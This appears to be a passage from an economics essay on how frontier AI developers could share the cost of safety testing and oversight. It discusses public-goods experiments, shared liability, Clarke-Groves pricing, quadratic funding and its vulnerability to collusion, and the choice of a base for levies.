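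They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer could push the chance of a disaster close to zero. Once the others can no longer compete, the leader can be careful without risking its lead. A modest subsidy sometimes raised the chance of a disaster, because it could intensify the race. The result for large subsidies fits the example of A and its smaller rivals, in which a dominant developer funds more shared work than an evenly matched group would. But relying on dominance for safety means accepting a near-monopoly, which has obvious drawbacks.

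The burden of a contribution also depends on what the developer gives up to make it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies one AI company whose regulator wants it to use more compute for safety research. The company can take that compute from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models. Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose.

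In Gan's baseline, it is cheaper to take compute from capability research than from customers if customers would get less than 63.5 per cent of the company's compute once it had finished developing its most advanced model. Above that level, taking it from customers is cheaper. This threshold comes from a hypothetical scenario in which a regulator chooses the source. A developer deciding for itself would probably be more reluctant to slow its research, because a rival might overtake it. Gan's model has only one developer and represents the rival as a limit on delays.

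### What people do with real money

In the simplest experiments, a few people choose how much to contribute and can free-ride on the others. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) surveys dozens of these and describes a typical one. Four students get $5 each and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar a student puts in returns 50 cents to that student and $1.50 in total to the other three, so a purely selfish student gives nothing. If everyone gave everything, each student would leave with $10.

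Students typically give between 40 and 60 per cent of the maximum. This is less than would be best for the group, but it contradicts the prediction that people will free-ride completely.

How much people give depends heavily on how much they get back. Ledyard describes a study by Isaac, Walker and Thomas in which groups of four or ten students played ten rounds. When each dollar given returned 75 cents to the giver, students gave 60 per cent of their money in the first round and 57 per cent in the last. When it returned 30 cents, giving fell from 43 to 17 per cent. Groups of ten gave no less than groups of four. In the developers' example, B gets back 67 cents from the next dollar it gives and D only 25 cents. If developers behaved like these students, B might keep giving something, while D's contributions would shrink.

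The decline is worrying because safety work needs money every year. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) found a likely cause. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student gave to the group returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Each student filled in a table of how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. The experimenters used one randomly chosen student's table in each group to work out the real payments, so careless answers could cost money.

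Half the students, 22 of them, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of these matched the others' average exactly, and most gave somewhat less. Thirteen students gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Six raised their contributions as the others gave more, but only up to a point, and then lowered them. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

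This is enough to make giving collapse. Suppose a group has one free-rider and three members who each give 80 per cent of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they each give about 5.3 in the next round, then 2.8, then 1.5. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) later attributed the decline to such imperfect matching. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2025) reports that many participants in later studies were also conditional cooperators.

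Letting people talk to each other is one of the most reliable ways to get them to give more. In an experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, cited in Ledyard's survey, 31 per cent contributed without discussion and 71 per cent contributed after discussing the problem. Researchers weren't sure whether discussion raised contributions because people made promises or because they began to feel like a group.

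Punishment also raises contributions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Players punished free-riders heavily, even though it cost them money and brought them no material benefit, and they punished most severely those who fell furthest below the group's standard. Contributions rose sharply as a result. Developers can't cut each other's earnings this way, but they can criticise a free-rider in public or refuse to work with it.

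In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), James Andreoni tested whether compulsory contributions crowd out voluntary ones. In one version of the game, a tax moved tokens from each player into the shared pot. A selfish player should have cut voluntary giving by the full amount of the tax. On average, players cut it by only about 70 per cent of the tax, so the tax raised the total somewhat. One explanation is that people get some satisfaction from giving that they don't get from paying a tax. Andreoni had already argued in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) that a theory of charity needs such motives, since the standard model implies that the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows.

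Groups will also bind themselves to contribute if they get the chance. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), each member of a four-person group decided whether to join an organisation that would force its members to contribute. Those who joined then voted on whether to set it up, and anyone who stayed out could still free-ride. Players often formed these organisations and did better with them, but they were unwilling to form one when someone had stayed out, even where the members could have gained.

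The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI face a similar choice, because Meta may stay out. Suppose A, B and C agree to spend $125 million, the best total for the three of them, and D refuses to join. Compared with leaving everything to A, the three together gain about $27 million after the extra cost, and D gains $11 million without paying. Going ahead is still the sensible choice, but the experiment suggests that annoyance at D could stop them.

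### A few companies are not a room of students

These experiments are good evidence that the simple model leaves out something about people, but they are weaker evidence about companies. In Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment, students earned about $21 each and nobody's job depended on the result, whereas a chief executive who gives away $50 million has to justify it to a board.

The laboratory games also leave out competition, the most important feature of frontier developers' situation. Unlike a developer, a student doesn't risk losing customers when another player gains a dollar. If rivalry works as it does in the example, developers will give less than students would.

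Developers are also much more unequal than most laboratory groups. Ledyard tentatively concluded that differences between players reduce contributions, especially when the players know about them and play repeatedly. Both conditions apply to AI companies, which know roughly how large their rivals are and will face the same problem every year. But a large developer can have a selfish reason to pay, as A does, whereas in most of these games every player's best selfish choice is to give nothing.

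Other differences make higher contributions more likely. The students were usually anonymous, while the frontier developers are well known. Developers can also talk before they decide, which raised contributions most in the laboratory, although competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

We therefore can't use the experiments to predict what share of the bill OpenAI or Google would pay. They do give some reason to expect that companies will contribute more when they can see what others give, and that one prominent free-rider can lead the rest to contribute less. After reviewing about 40 papers, Ledyard warned that "nothing is known for sure" in this field.

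### Reasons to pay more

Besides funding the shared work, a public contribution can improve a developer's reputation with customers, governments and potential employees. Suppose each dollar given earns the giver 40 cents' worth of goodwill. A would then raise its payment from $60 million to $100 million, because it would keep giving until the next dollar brought it only 60 cents of benefit from the programme itself. B, C and D would still give nothing.

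The goodwill a developer earns by contributing depends on people knowing how much it gave, which the AI Safety Fund's combined total doesn't show. Developers who contribute for their reputation also have more reason to fund work that makes a good announcement, which maintaining an incident database for ten years probably doesn't.

Developers may also fund shared work because they fear regulation and hope that governments will then see no need for a levy. Other industries have tried this with mixed results. But the threat of a levy doesn't motivate every developer equally. In the table, a compulsory programme of $140 million makes the smaller developers, B, C and D, worse off, so they have a reason to contribute voluntarily to avoid it. The same programme makes A, which now pays for everything, $51 million better off, so A has a reason to lobby for the levy.

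Developers might also pay because an accident at a rival would hurt them. Customers might stop trusting AI in general, and lawmakers might restrict every company after one company's mistake. Suppose this fear adds 20 to each developer's b. A now spends $80 million instead of $60 million, and the best total rises from $140 million to $220 million because all four developers have more to lose. The shortfall therefore grows from $80 million to $140 million, even though voluntary giving has increased.

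### Making rivals pay for each other's accidents

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes to strengthen this last motive by law. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman models this on American insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that has gone bankrupt.

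At present a company can't lose more than it has. Friedman notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. Damage beyond what would bankrupt a company costs it nothing, so it has too little reason to prevent that damage. If its rivals had to share the cost it couldn't pay, they would have a reason to prevent the damage too. They might watch each other more closely, agree on common safety practices, or develop safety tools and give them away.

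Suppose an accident does $500 billion of damage and the company responsible can pay only $200 billion. Three rivals must cover the other $300 billion, in shares of $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion. If the chance of such an accident is one in a thousand each year, their expected annual losses are $150 million, $90 million and $60 million. A testing programme that halved the chance would cut their combined expected losses by $150 million a year. That is more than the best budget in the earlier example, so a credible liability rule could change how much developers were willing to spend.

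Shared liability wouldn't end free-riding. The programme is worth $75 million a year to the rival with the largest share, but that rival would still be better off if the other two paid for it. Shared liability gives everyone a larger stake in the work but doesn't determine who pays, so it would work better alongside a rule for dividing the cost than as a replacement for one.

Companies may take more risks if their rivals have to pay part of the bill. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company pay until it has nothing left. That could be a mistake if the company was close to an important safety breakthrough, or if its collapse would put its technology in worse hands. Friedman therefore also considers a fixed threshold above which rivals would pay, with their payments treated as loans the company must repay.

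Friedman would divide the excess in proportion to each company's risk, estimated from figures such as its compute, model size and AI revenue. This is meant to reward caution, but those figures mostly measure how big a company is. A company that doubled its safety spending and stayed the same size would owe the same as before, unless the formula also counted its precautions.

Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts, since developers will have little to fear from sharing liability if judges rarely hold anyone liable. And even the whole industry might not have enough money to pay for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

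## Can developers be made to report truthfully what the shared work is worth to them?

Charging each developer according to what the shared work is worth to it sounds fair, and in principle it would also solve the funding problem. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed the idea in 1919. Each participant would pay its own price for the public good, set so that all of them wanted the same amount of it. In the earlier example with four developers, A would pay about 43 cents of each dollar spent, B 29, C 18 and D 11. At those prices each developer, considering only its own gain, would want a budget of $140 million, which is also the best total for the group.

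Setting these prices requires knowing how much each developer gains. *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) assigns the task to a "fictitious auctioneer" who knows everyone's values and costs. A real fund would have to ask the developers, and Paul Samuelson warned in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

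### A testing centre that never opens

Suppose the four developers are deciding whether to open a testing centre that costs $100 million. It is worth $60 million to A, $40 million to B, $25 million to C and $15 million to D. The total is $140 million, so they should open it. Each developer states a value. If the stated values total at least $100 million, the centre opens and the developers split the cost in proportion to those values.

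If everyone is honest, A pays about $43 million and comes out $17 million ahead. But if A said the centre was worth only $20 million to it, the stated values would still add up to $100 million and the centre would still open. A would then pay $20 million, and the other three would pay exactly what the centre is worth to them, so A would get the whole $40 million gain.

B, C and D can reason the same way. If the others are honest, their statements reach $100 million without B's, so B does best to state zero. The same is true for C and D. If all four act on this reasoning, the statements add up to $20 million and the centre never opens.

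Developer A could understate what a testing centre is worth to it without telling an obvious lie. An auditor can check a company's revenue, but nobody outside A knows the centre's value to A, and A itself may have only a rough idea. Its finance department could defend $20 million as a cautious estimate.

### Charging each developer only for the gap

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a remedy in the early 1970s. Each developer still states a value, and the centre still opens if the values cover the cost. But each developer pays only what the others' statements leave uncovered:

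payment by developer i = max(0, C − Wᵢ)

where C is the cost of the centre and Wᵢ is the sum of the values that everyone else states. B, C and D together state $80 million, so A pays the missing $20 million. The statements of A, C and D already reach $100 million, so B pays nothing. C and D pay nothing either.

A's own statement no longer affects its price, only whether the centre opens. If A states $30 million, it still pays $20 million. If it states $10 million, the centre doesn't open and A loses a net gain of $40 million. Overstating changes the outcome only when an honest statement would have been too low to open the centre, and A would then pay more than the centre is worth to it. So A can't gain by misstating its value, whatever the others do.

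The centre costs $100 million, but the developers have paid only $20 million. Delacrétaz and colleagues explain the $80 million shortfall by proving that each participant's payment under this method equals the lowest Lindahl price it could face. These lowest prices can't all apply at once, because A's assumes that B, C and D pay everything the centre is worth to them, while B's, which is zero, assumes that A, C and D do.

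A government could supply the missing $80 million and would get in return a reliable answer to whether the centre is worth opening. But taxpayers would then be paying four-fifths of the bill for a service to some of the world's richest companies.

### Why no cleverer formula closes the gap

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only methods in the family that Groves proposed can make honesty everyone's best policy, regardless of what others do, and always lead the group to the efficient decision. They later showed that such methods can't always balance the budget. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, extended this result to a somewhat weaker standard of honesty for groups of more than two that treat their members alike.

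The budget need not fall short, though. Hellwig analyses a version in which every participant owes an equal share of the cost by default and pays extra only if its statement changes the decision. In the example, each developer would owe $25 million. No single statement changes the decision, so nobody pays extra and the centre gets its $100 million. A developer still can't do better by lying. But D pays $25 million for something worth $15 million to it, and would leave if it could.

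The table shows the four outcomes for the $100 million centre, in millions of dollars and with rounded payments.

| Developer | Value of the centre | Proportional, all honest | Proportional, A states 20 | Clarke-Groves, voluntary | Clarke-Groves, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 43 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 29 | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 18 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| D | 15 | 11 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
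| Total | 140 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

Even with compulsory shares, the developers can end up paying more than the centre costs. If the centre cost $120 million, each default share would be $30 million. B, C and D would owe $90 million between them for something worth $80 million to them, so without A they would reject it. A's statement changes the decision, so A pays the $10 million difference on top of its share. The developers then pay $130 million for a $120 million centre. Returning the extra $10 million to them would generally give someone a reason to change its statement, so the money has to leave the group. Hellwig shows that this surplus tends to vanish as the number of participants grows very large, but that doesn't help an industry with only a handful of payers.

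The equal-shares version is effectively a fixed-share system, because a rule determines most of how the centre's cost is divided. The developers' stated values serve as a vote on whether to open the centre. That seems a more promising use for them than setting how much each developer pays.

If participation has to be voluntary, the theoretical results are more discouraging. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when a group must agree unanimously, its chance of agreeing on a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, lists the conditions behind the result: each member's value is private and independent of the others', members contribute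 voluntarily, the budget balances, and the group can't exclude anyone from the benefits.

Frontier AI doesn't match these conditions closely. Four developers are not a very large group, and each knows that its own statement could decide the outcome. Their values are probably not independent either, since a serious accident would make testing more valuable to all of them. Economists have designed schemes that use such links between values to get honest reports. Hellwig notes that these schemes tend to be fragile because they work only if the designer knows what the participants believe about each other.

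Under a method devised by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, which Hellwig generalises, the budget balances and participants are willing to join before they know what the shared work is worth to them. Some would want to leave once they found out. A consortium would therefore do well to sign its funding agreement early, but the frontier developers already have a fair idea of which of them stands to gain most. The method also requires the designer to know how likely each possible valuation is.

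Dearden suggests excluding some people from the benefits, which gives everyone a reason not to understate by too much what the benefits are worth to them. Suppose the centre opens only if some group of developers will split the cost equally, and only those developers can use it. If it cost $100 million, it would never open, because a four-way split would be too expensive for D, a three-way split for C, and a two-way split for B. If it cost $70 million, A, B and C would pay about $23 million each, and D would have no access, though letting D in might cost nothing. With safety tests, excluding D would leave a frontier developer less able to find dangerous flaws in its own models.

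### Two developers are enough to cheat

Under Clarke's and Groves's methods, a developer acting alone can't gain by lying. But Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, noted that any two participants can beat such a method if both announce very large values. In the example, one false statement is enough. If B states $60 million instead of $40 million, the others' statements cover the whole cost without A, so A pays nothing. B wasn't paying anyway, so the lie costs B nothing, and the developers now contribute nothing to the $100 million centre.

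They could also get centres opened that aren't worth the cost. If the centre cost $200 million, A and B could each state a value of $200 million. The centre would open, no developer would pay, and the public would spend $200 million on something worth $140 million to the developers.

With only four developers, each has more reason to report honestly, but collusion is also easier. Green and Laffont pointed out that people in a large population have less reason to care whether they report honestly, because one statement rarely changes the result. Would-be colluders in a large population also have trouble finding each other, whereas the heads of the frontier companies already meet to discuss safety standards. I expect collusion would be the bigger problem, even if competition law discouraged it.

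Laboratory results aren't encouraging either. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran simple tests of Clarke's method and found that misreporting was much more expensive than they had expected. They couldn't say why people misreported. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) offered a likely reason, which is that in any situation some dishonest statements do just as well as the honest one. When the others state $80 million, A gets the same result from stating $20 million, $60 million or $500 million, so it won't learn from experience that honesty is best. A company can hire an economist to explain this, so confusion should matter less for developers than for the subjects.

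### Pledges that bind only if enough money comes in

A much simpler approach is an assurance contract, in which each developer pledges money on condition that total pledges reach a target. If they fall short, the developers get their money back.

The refund removes the fear of paying for a centre that never opens, but developers are still tempted to let others pay. Any set of pledges that adds up to exactly $100 million is stable, provided no developer pledges more than the centre is worth to it, because a developer that cut its pledge would lose the centre. A could end up paying anything between $20 million and $60 million. The developers therefore have $40 million to bargain over, and they may hold out for so much of it that the pledges fall short.

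A levy could apply to the whole industry once developers with, say, two-thirds of its revenue had agreed to it. Holdouts would then have to pay too, which would remove the temptation to let others pay. Dearden notes that dropping the need for unanimous consent may solve the free-rider problem, but outvoted developers might have to pay more than the work was worth to them.

An organiser can also offer pledgers a bonus if the campaign fails, as the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed, which makes pledging worthwhile even for someone who expects failure. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, argue that this isn't enough to fund public goods in general, because it depends on the benefits jumping at exactly the target. A testing centre with $95 million would probably be nearly as useful as one with $100 million. If the developers expect the organisers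 to go ahead with $95 million, a $100 million target isn't credible.

Conditional pledges suit items with a definite price, such as a building or a computing cluster. They suit an annual research budget less well, because it can always be a little smaller.

### Matching what developers give

A government or philanthropist can also add money to whatever the developers contribute. In the earlier programme, whose budget could be any size, A alone contributed $60 million. If the government matches contributions dollar for dollar, an extra dollar of testing costs A only 50 cents, and A keeps paying until the total reaches $120 million. A still pays $60 million, the government pays the other $60 million, and B, C and D still give nothing. To reach the best total of $140 million, the government would have to pay $80 million.

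Existing matching schemes often offer everyone the same rate. Buterin and colleagues give the example of New York City, which matched small contributions to candidates for city office at six to one, up to $175. They point out that the rates and limits sponsors set are often largely arbitrary.

*Lindahl pricing, three ways* (Chan and Dinelli, 2021) shows that matching contributions at a different rate for each contributor can reproduce Lindahl's prices. D would pay 11 cents towards each dollar of testing and the others would pay the remaining 89. This would bring in the smaller developers, but whoever sets the rates has to know what the programme is worth to each developer, which the developers have reason to hide.

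### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues designed a match that doesn't require anyone to state a value. Under quadratic funding, a project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. A sponsor pays the difference between F and what the contributors gave. Suppose four developers give a project $9 million, $4 million, $1 million and $1 million. The square roots add up to 7, so the project receives $49 million, of which the sponsor pays $34 million. If one developer gave the whole $15 million, the project would receive $15 million and the sponsor would pay nothing.

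The formula gives small contributors the strongest incentive to give more, because they are the most tempted to free-ride. In the four-developer programme, A would contribute about $26 million, B $11 million, C $4 million and D $2 million, and the budget would reach the ideal $140 million. At that point, another dollar from A would add about $2.30 to the budget, and another dollar from D would add about $9.30.

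The sponsor's share of that budget is $97 million. The developers can ignore this cost if the sponsor is a philanthropist, but they will give less if they expect to repay it through a levy. Buterin and colleagues estimate the damage from such a levy for a large population, in which each person pays a tiny part of it, but with only four developers, each would pay enough to notice. If they had to cover the match in equal shares, the budget would fall to about $83 million and D would stop contributing. A fixed levy collected beforehand would avoid this, though the match might have to shrink to fit the money available.

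Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes something close to this for AI safety research. Developers would pay the government a compulsory fee for each large training run, in return for cover against disasters that private insurers can't insure. Developers and research institutions would propose safety projects, and part of the fee revenue would top up developers' contributions to those projects according to the quadratic funding formula.

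The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, about the risks. Its choice of questions would show developers which risks they must reduce to lower their fees. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Developers would still want to play down the risks, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. This borrows the best feature of the Clarke-Groves method but shares its weakness, since developers could agree to play down each other's risks. Trout proposes heavy fines for this and rewards for whistleblowers.

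Quadratic funding is also easy to exploit with fake contributors. A developer that gives $16 million in its own name attracts no match. If it instead gives $4 million through each of four supposedly independent companies, the project receives $64 million. Buterin and colleagues say that a scheme can't work without effective identity checks.

Evidence on the scale of the problem comes from quadratic voting, a related method that gives people votes in proportion to the square root of what they commit. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculates what an attacker would have to spend to match the honest voters' power in five organisations that govern themselves through cryptocurrency tokens. Under quadratic voting, splitting the money among many accounts made this 1,172 to 4,039 times cheaper than under ordinary voting by tokens. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, about $75,000 was enough.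 Frontier developers are much easier to identify than anonymous account holders, but a fund would still have to treat a developer and its subsidiaries, and perhaps its close business partners, as one contributor.

Identity checks don't stop real contributors from coordinating. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two verified voters who support each other's favourite projects can each raise their voting power by about 41 per cent. The same arrangement is profitable under quadratic funding, according to *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020). Suppose two developers each put $5 million into their own project and $5 million into the other's. Each project then receives $20 million, double the $10 million each developer spent. If one developer breaks the deal and gives nothing, the other gets back only $5 million.

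Buterin and colleagues hope that such deals will often collapse. In their example, 100 people each put $1,000 into a shared project and divide the proceeds, and one who secretly withholds the $1,000 ends up $801 better off. But their sponsor pays only a tenth of the full quadratic amount. With full matching, four developers that each put $10 million into a jointly owned project would receive $40 million each. One that withheld its contribution would save $10 million but receive only $22.5 million, so it would lose by cheating. A lower match makes collusion less stable but gives honest projects less money.

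An auditor would struggle to tell this kind of deal from ordinary cooperation, since two developers may have good reasons to fund each other's safety research. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that their method is meant to encourage cooperation but relies on contributors not already having close ties. The frontier developers already have a trade association and are setting up a standards body together.

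## How should a compulsory share be calculated?

A rule for compulsory shares needs an **assessment base**, the quantity that determines how much of the total each developer pays. New York's RAISE Act calls for "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify a base. Revenue, training compute or development spending could each serve as the base, and in the example below the choice changes one developer's bill fivefold.

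Arguments about the base usually appeal to one of three principles: developers should pay for the costs they cause, for the benefits they receive, or according to what they can afford. Charging for benefits is hardest, because developers have good reason to understate them.

### One testing facility, four developers

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, all need a secure facility for testing their models. A's models are the most demanding and need a $100 million facility. B would need only a $70 million facility, C a $40 million one and D a $20 million one. A's facility could also be used to test the others' models at no extra cost, so the four build one together for $100 million. Their annual revenues are $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion.

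Under equal shares of $25 million, the smaller developers subsidise the largest one. D pays $5 million more than the $20 million it would have needed to build its own facility. C and D together pay $50 million when $40 million would have been enough for both, and B, C and D together pay $75 million when $70 million would have been enough for all three.

Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, rejects any rule that makes a group pay more than a facility of its own would cost. The law might require developers to use the shared facility, in which case D couldn't leave. Thomson thinks the comparison is still a useful test of fairness when leaving isn't an option.

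Sharing the cost in proportion to revenue passes this test. A pays $50 million, B $30 million, C $15 million and D $5 million, which is 0.1 per cent of revenue for each. But it passes partly by luck, because if D were the small AI laboratory of a company with $50 billion in sales, it could pay far more than its own facility would cost.

The next rule bases shares only on what each developer needs. All four need the first $20 million of the facility, so they pay $5 million each. A, B and C need the next $20 million and pay $6.67 million each. A and B split the next $30 million, and A pays the last $30 million alone. The totals are $56.67 million for A, $26.67 million for B, $11.67 million for C and $5 million for D.

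Thomson notes that people often propose this rule when they first hear the problem, and that it is a standard way to divide the cost of irrigation ditches. It had also already been proposed for airport landing charges, because large aircraft need longer runways than small ones, when Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that it gives the same answer as the Shapley value, a general method of dividing costs or gains among people who cooperate.

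The Shapley value is calculated as if the developers arrived one at a time, in random order. Each pays for any extension it needs when it arrives, and its final bill is its average payment over all possible orders. D pays $20 million if it arrives first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Otherwise the facility is already big enough and D pays nothing, so its average is $5 million. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* proves that this is the only rule that meets a short list of natural requirements for sharing the cost of a runway.

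| Developer | Needs a facility costing ($m) | Revenue ($bn) | Equal shares ($m) | By revenue ($m) | Shapley ($m) | Shapley weighted by revenue ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 56.67 | 69.28 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 26.67 | 23.57 |
| C | 40 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 11.67 | 6.16 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In this example, equal shares reflect equal membership, the revenue rule reflects ability to pay, and the Shapley rule charges developers for the costs they cause. The last column combines the revenue and Shapley rules by splitting the cost of each part of the facility among the developers that need it, in proportion to their revenue.

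A could object to all three of the rules that charge it most, on the grounds that the other developers need a $70 million facility anyway and it should pay only for the extra $30 million. If each developer, from smallest to largest, pays only the cost it adds, A and B pay $30 million each and C and D pay $20 million each. This rule also passes Thomson's test, but D gains nothing from sharing. It pays as much as its own facility would have cost, even though three other companies use the same rooms. At the other extreme, Thomson describes a rule that makes everyone's savings as equal as possible without paying anyone to take part. D then pays nothing and A pays about $63 million. The test therefore rules out equal shares but permits very different charges.

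Each developer's share also changes if the developers use the facility unequally. The aviation rule counts landings, so an airline with many flights pays more. If A tests four models and the others test one each, counting tests instead of companies raises A's bill to about $79 million and lowers D's to about $3 million.

Newcomers can pay much less under the Shapley rule than under equal shares. If a fifth developer joins with the same needs as D, it pays $4 million under the Shapley rule, and each of the others saves $1 million. Under equal shares, it pays $20 million and each of the others saves $5 million. Established developers therefore have a financial reason to prefer equal shares, even if the reason they give is simplicity.

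The rule assumes that needs run in order from small to large. A laboratory for biological tests and a network for simulated cyberattacks don't fit that pattern, because one developer may need the first and another the second. Developers would have to divide the cost of each separately. Someone also has to decide what each developer needs, and every developer will want its needs to be judged small.

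### What each base encourages

Running costs, unlike the cost of a building, often have no natural list of who needs what. The table gives a rough assessment of six possible bases for calculating shares.

| Base | Cost caused | Benefit received | Ability to pay | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Only for costs that don't depend on size | Poor | Poor | Favours large companies, and mergers |
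| Revenue | Poor | Rough | Good, though it ignores losses | Favours developers that spend heavily but sell little |
| Training compute | Good for monitoring, rough for testing | Rough | Rough | Discourages large training runs |
| AI development spending | Rough | Rough | Rough | Taxes safety research unless the rule exempts it |
| Models tested | Good for the tests themselves | Poor | Poor | Discourages testing |
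| Estimated risk | Good if the estimates are | Poor | Poor | Rewards caution, and lobbying about the estimates |

A share based on revenue would be easy to calculate, because companies already report their revenue to investors or tax authorities. But a company that spends billions on a dangerous model before selling anything would pay almost nothing, and so would one that gives its models away. A developer that loses money on every sale would pay as much as a profitable one with the same revenue.

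Training compute best matches the cost of inspecting data centres and tracking chips, but it is a weaker guide to danger. A developer that learned to train an equally capable model with half the compute would halve the compute it is charged for without making the model any safer. Charging for compute also makes large training runs more expensive, which could make developers either more or less careful, according to the model by Jensen and colleagues.

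Christoph warns in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that developers may break up their workloads to stay below a compute threshold. A charge on every operation would mostly remove the incentive to do this, since ten runs of 10²⁵ operations would cost the same as one run of 10²⁶. But many more developers would then have to pay, many of them harmless.

A share based on AI development spending would cover the heavily funded start-ups that a revenue-based share misses. But that spending includes safety researchers' salaries, so hiring more of them would raise a developer's bill. Exempting safety work would fix this, but it would also give developers a reason to label other work as safety research. Spending also depends on prices, so a company that makes its own chips, as Google does, may spend less on the same amount of computing than a rival that buys from Nvidia.

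A fee for each model tested makes sense for covering the cost of the test itself. In the earlier example, a testing centre had $50 million in fixed costs and $2 million in costs per test, and six developers each submitted one model. Recovering all of this through test fees would mean charging over $10 million per test. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer versions or combine several changes into one release, and under a voluntary scheme they might not submit the model. It would be better to charge $2 million per test and divide the $50 million some other way.

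Basing shares on estimated risk is attractive because it charges developers for what makes oversight necessary. A reader's comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to tax the data used in AI training, argued that the first company to train a more powerful model creates significant danger by advancing the frontier, while those that follow with similar models add less. Unlike a charge on compute, a charge on risk could reflect that difference. But nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well enough for such charges to survive a lawsuit. Using proxies for risk, such as those in Friedman's liability formula, means going back to charging by company size.

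Dividing a fixed total also weakens any reward for caution, because each developer pays according to its risk relative to its rivals. If all four developers halved their risk, their shares and bills would stay the same.

A fixed total is harder on the growth of small developers as well. Suppose the four divide $100 million a year by revenue. If A earns another $1 billion, its bill rises by about $0.50 million. If D earns another $1 billion, its bill rises by about $0.94 million. The extra revenue lowers the rate for everyone, and A, with half of all the revenue, gets much more of that reduction than D does. For a small increase in any base, the extra charge per unit is

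(T/X)(1 − s)

where T is the total bill, X is the sum of the base across all payers and s is the developer's own share of X. A flat rate of 0.1 per cent would charge A and D the same for the same growth, but the money it raised would then depend on how the industry was doing and not on what oversight cost.

### Small developers and companies that might leave

A flat fee burdens small developers most. The equal share of $25 million is 0.05 per cent of A's revenue and 0.5 per cent of D's. For a company with revenue of $500 million, it would be 5 per cent, which might deter an investor.

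Exempting small companies solves this but creates a jump in cost at the threshold. Suppose a fifth developer's revenue passes $500 million, the RAISE Act's threshold, and it joins the four in paying for a $100 million programme. Under equal shares, its bill goes from nothing to $20 million, and it might well delay a product launch until January to avoid this. Under a division by revenue, its bill would be about $500,000, which is hardly worth avoiding.

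Lawmakers could eliminate the jump by counting only the revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $501 million would then have a base of $1 million and pay about $1,000. The comment on *Data Taxation* proposed the same approach for large models. A new model with at least, say, 30 per cent as many parameters as the most advanced one would incur a levy proportional to how far it exceeded the threshold. Because the threshold moves with the leading model, it wouldn't go out of date as quickly as a fixed number.

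A programmer with a new model on a server in a garage would pay nothing under the proposals in this field, since a garage can't supply 10²⁶ operations. OpEdNews' *Big AI* gives such a programmer, who has neither a data centre nor a law firm, as an example of the newcomers that critics sometimes say AI rules are meant to keep out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, uses the 10²⁶ threshold in a blueprint for federal regulation and says it deliberately limits the rules to a handful of well-resourced developers. The worry is more serious for a company like D, which is big enough to pay but ten times smaller than the leader. The choice between equal shares and a revenue rule makes a $20 million difference to D.

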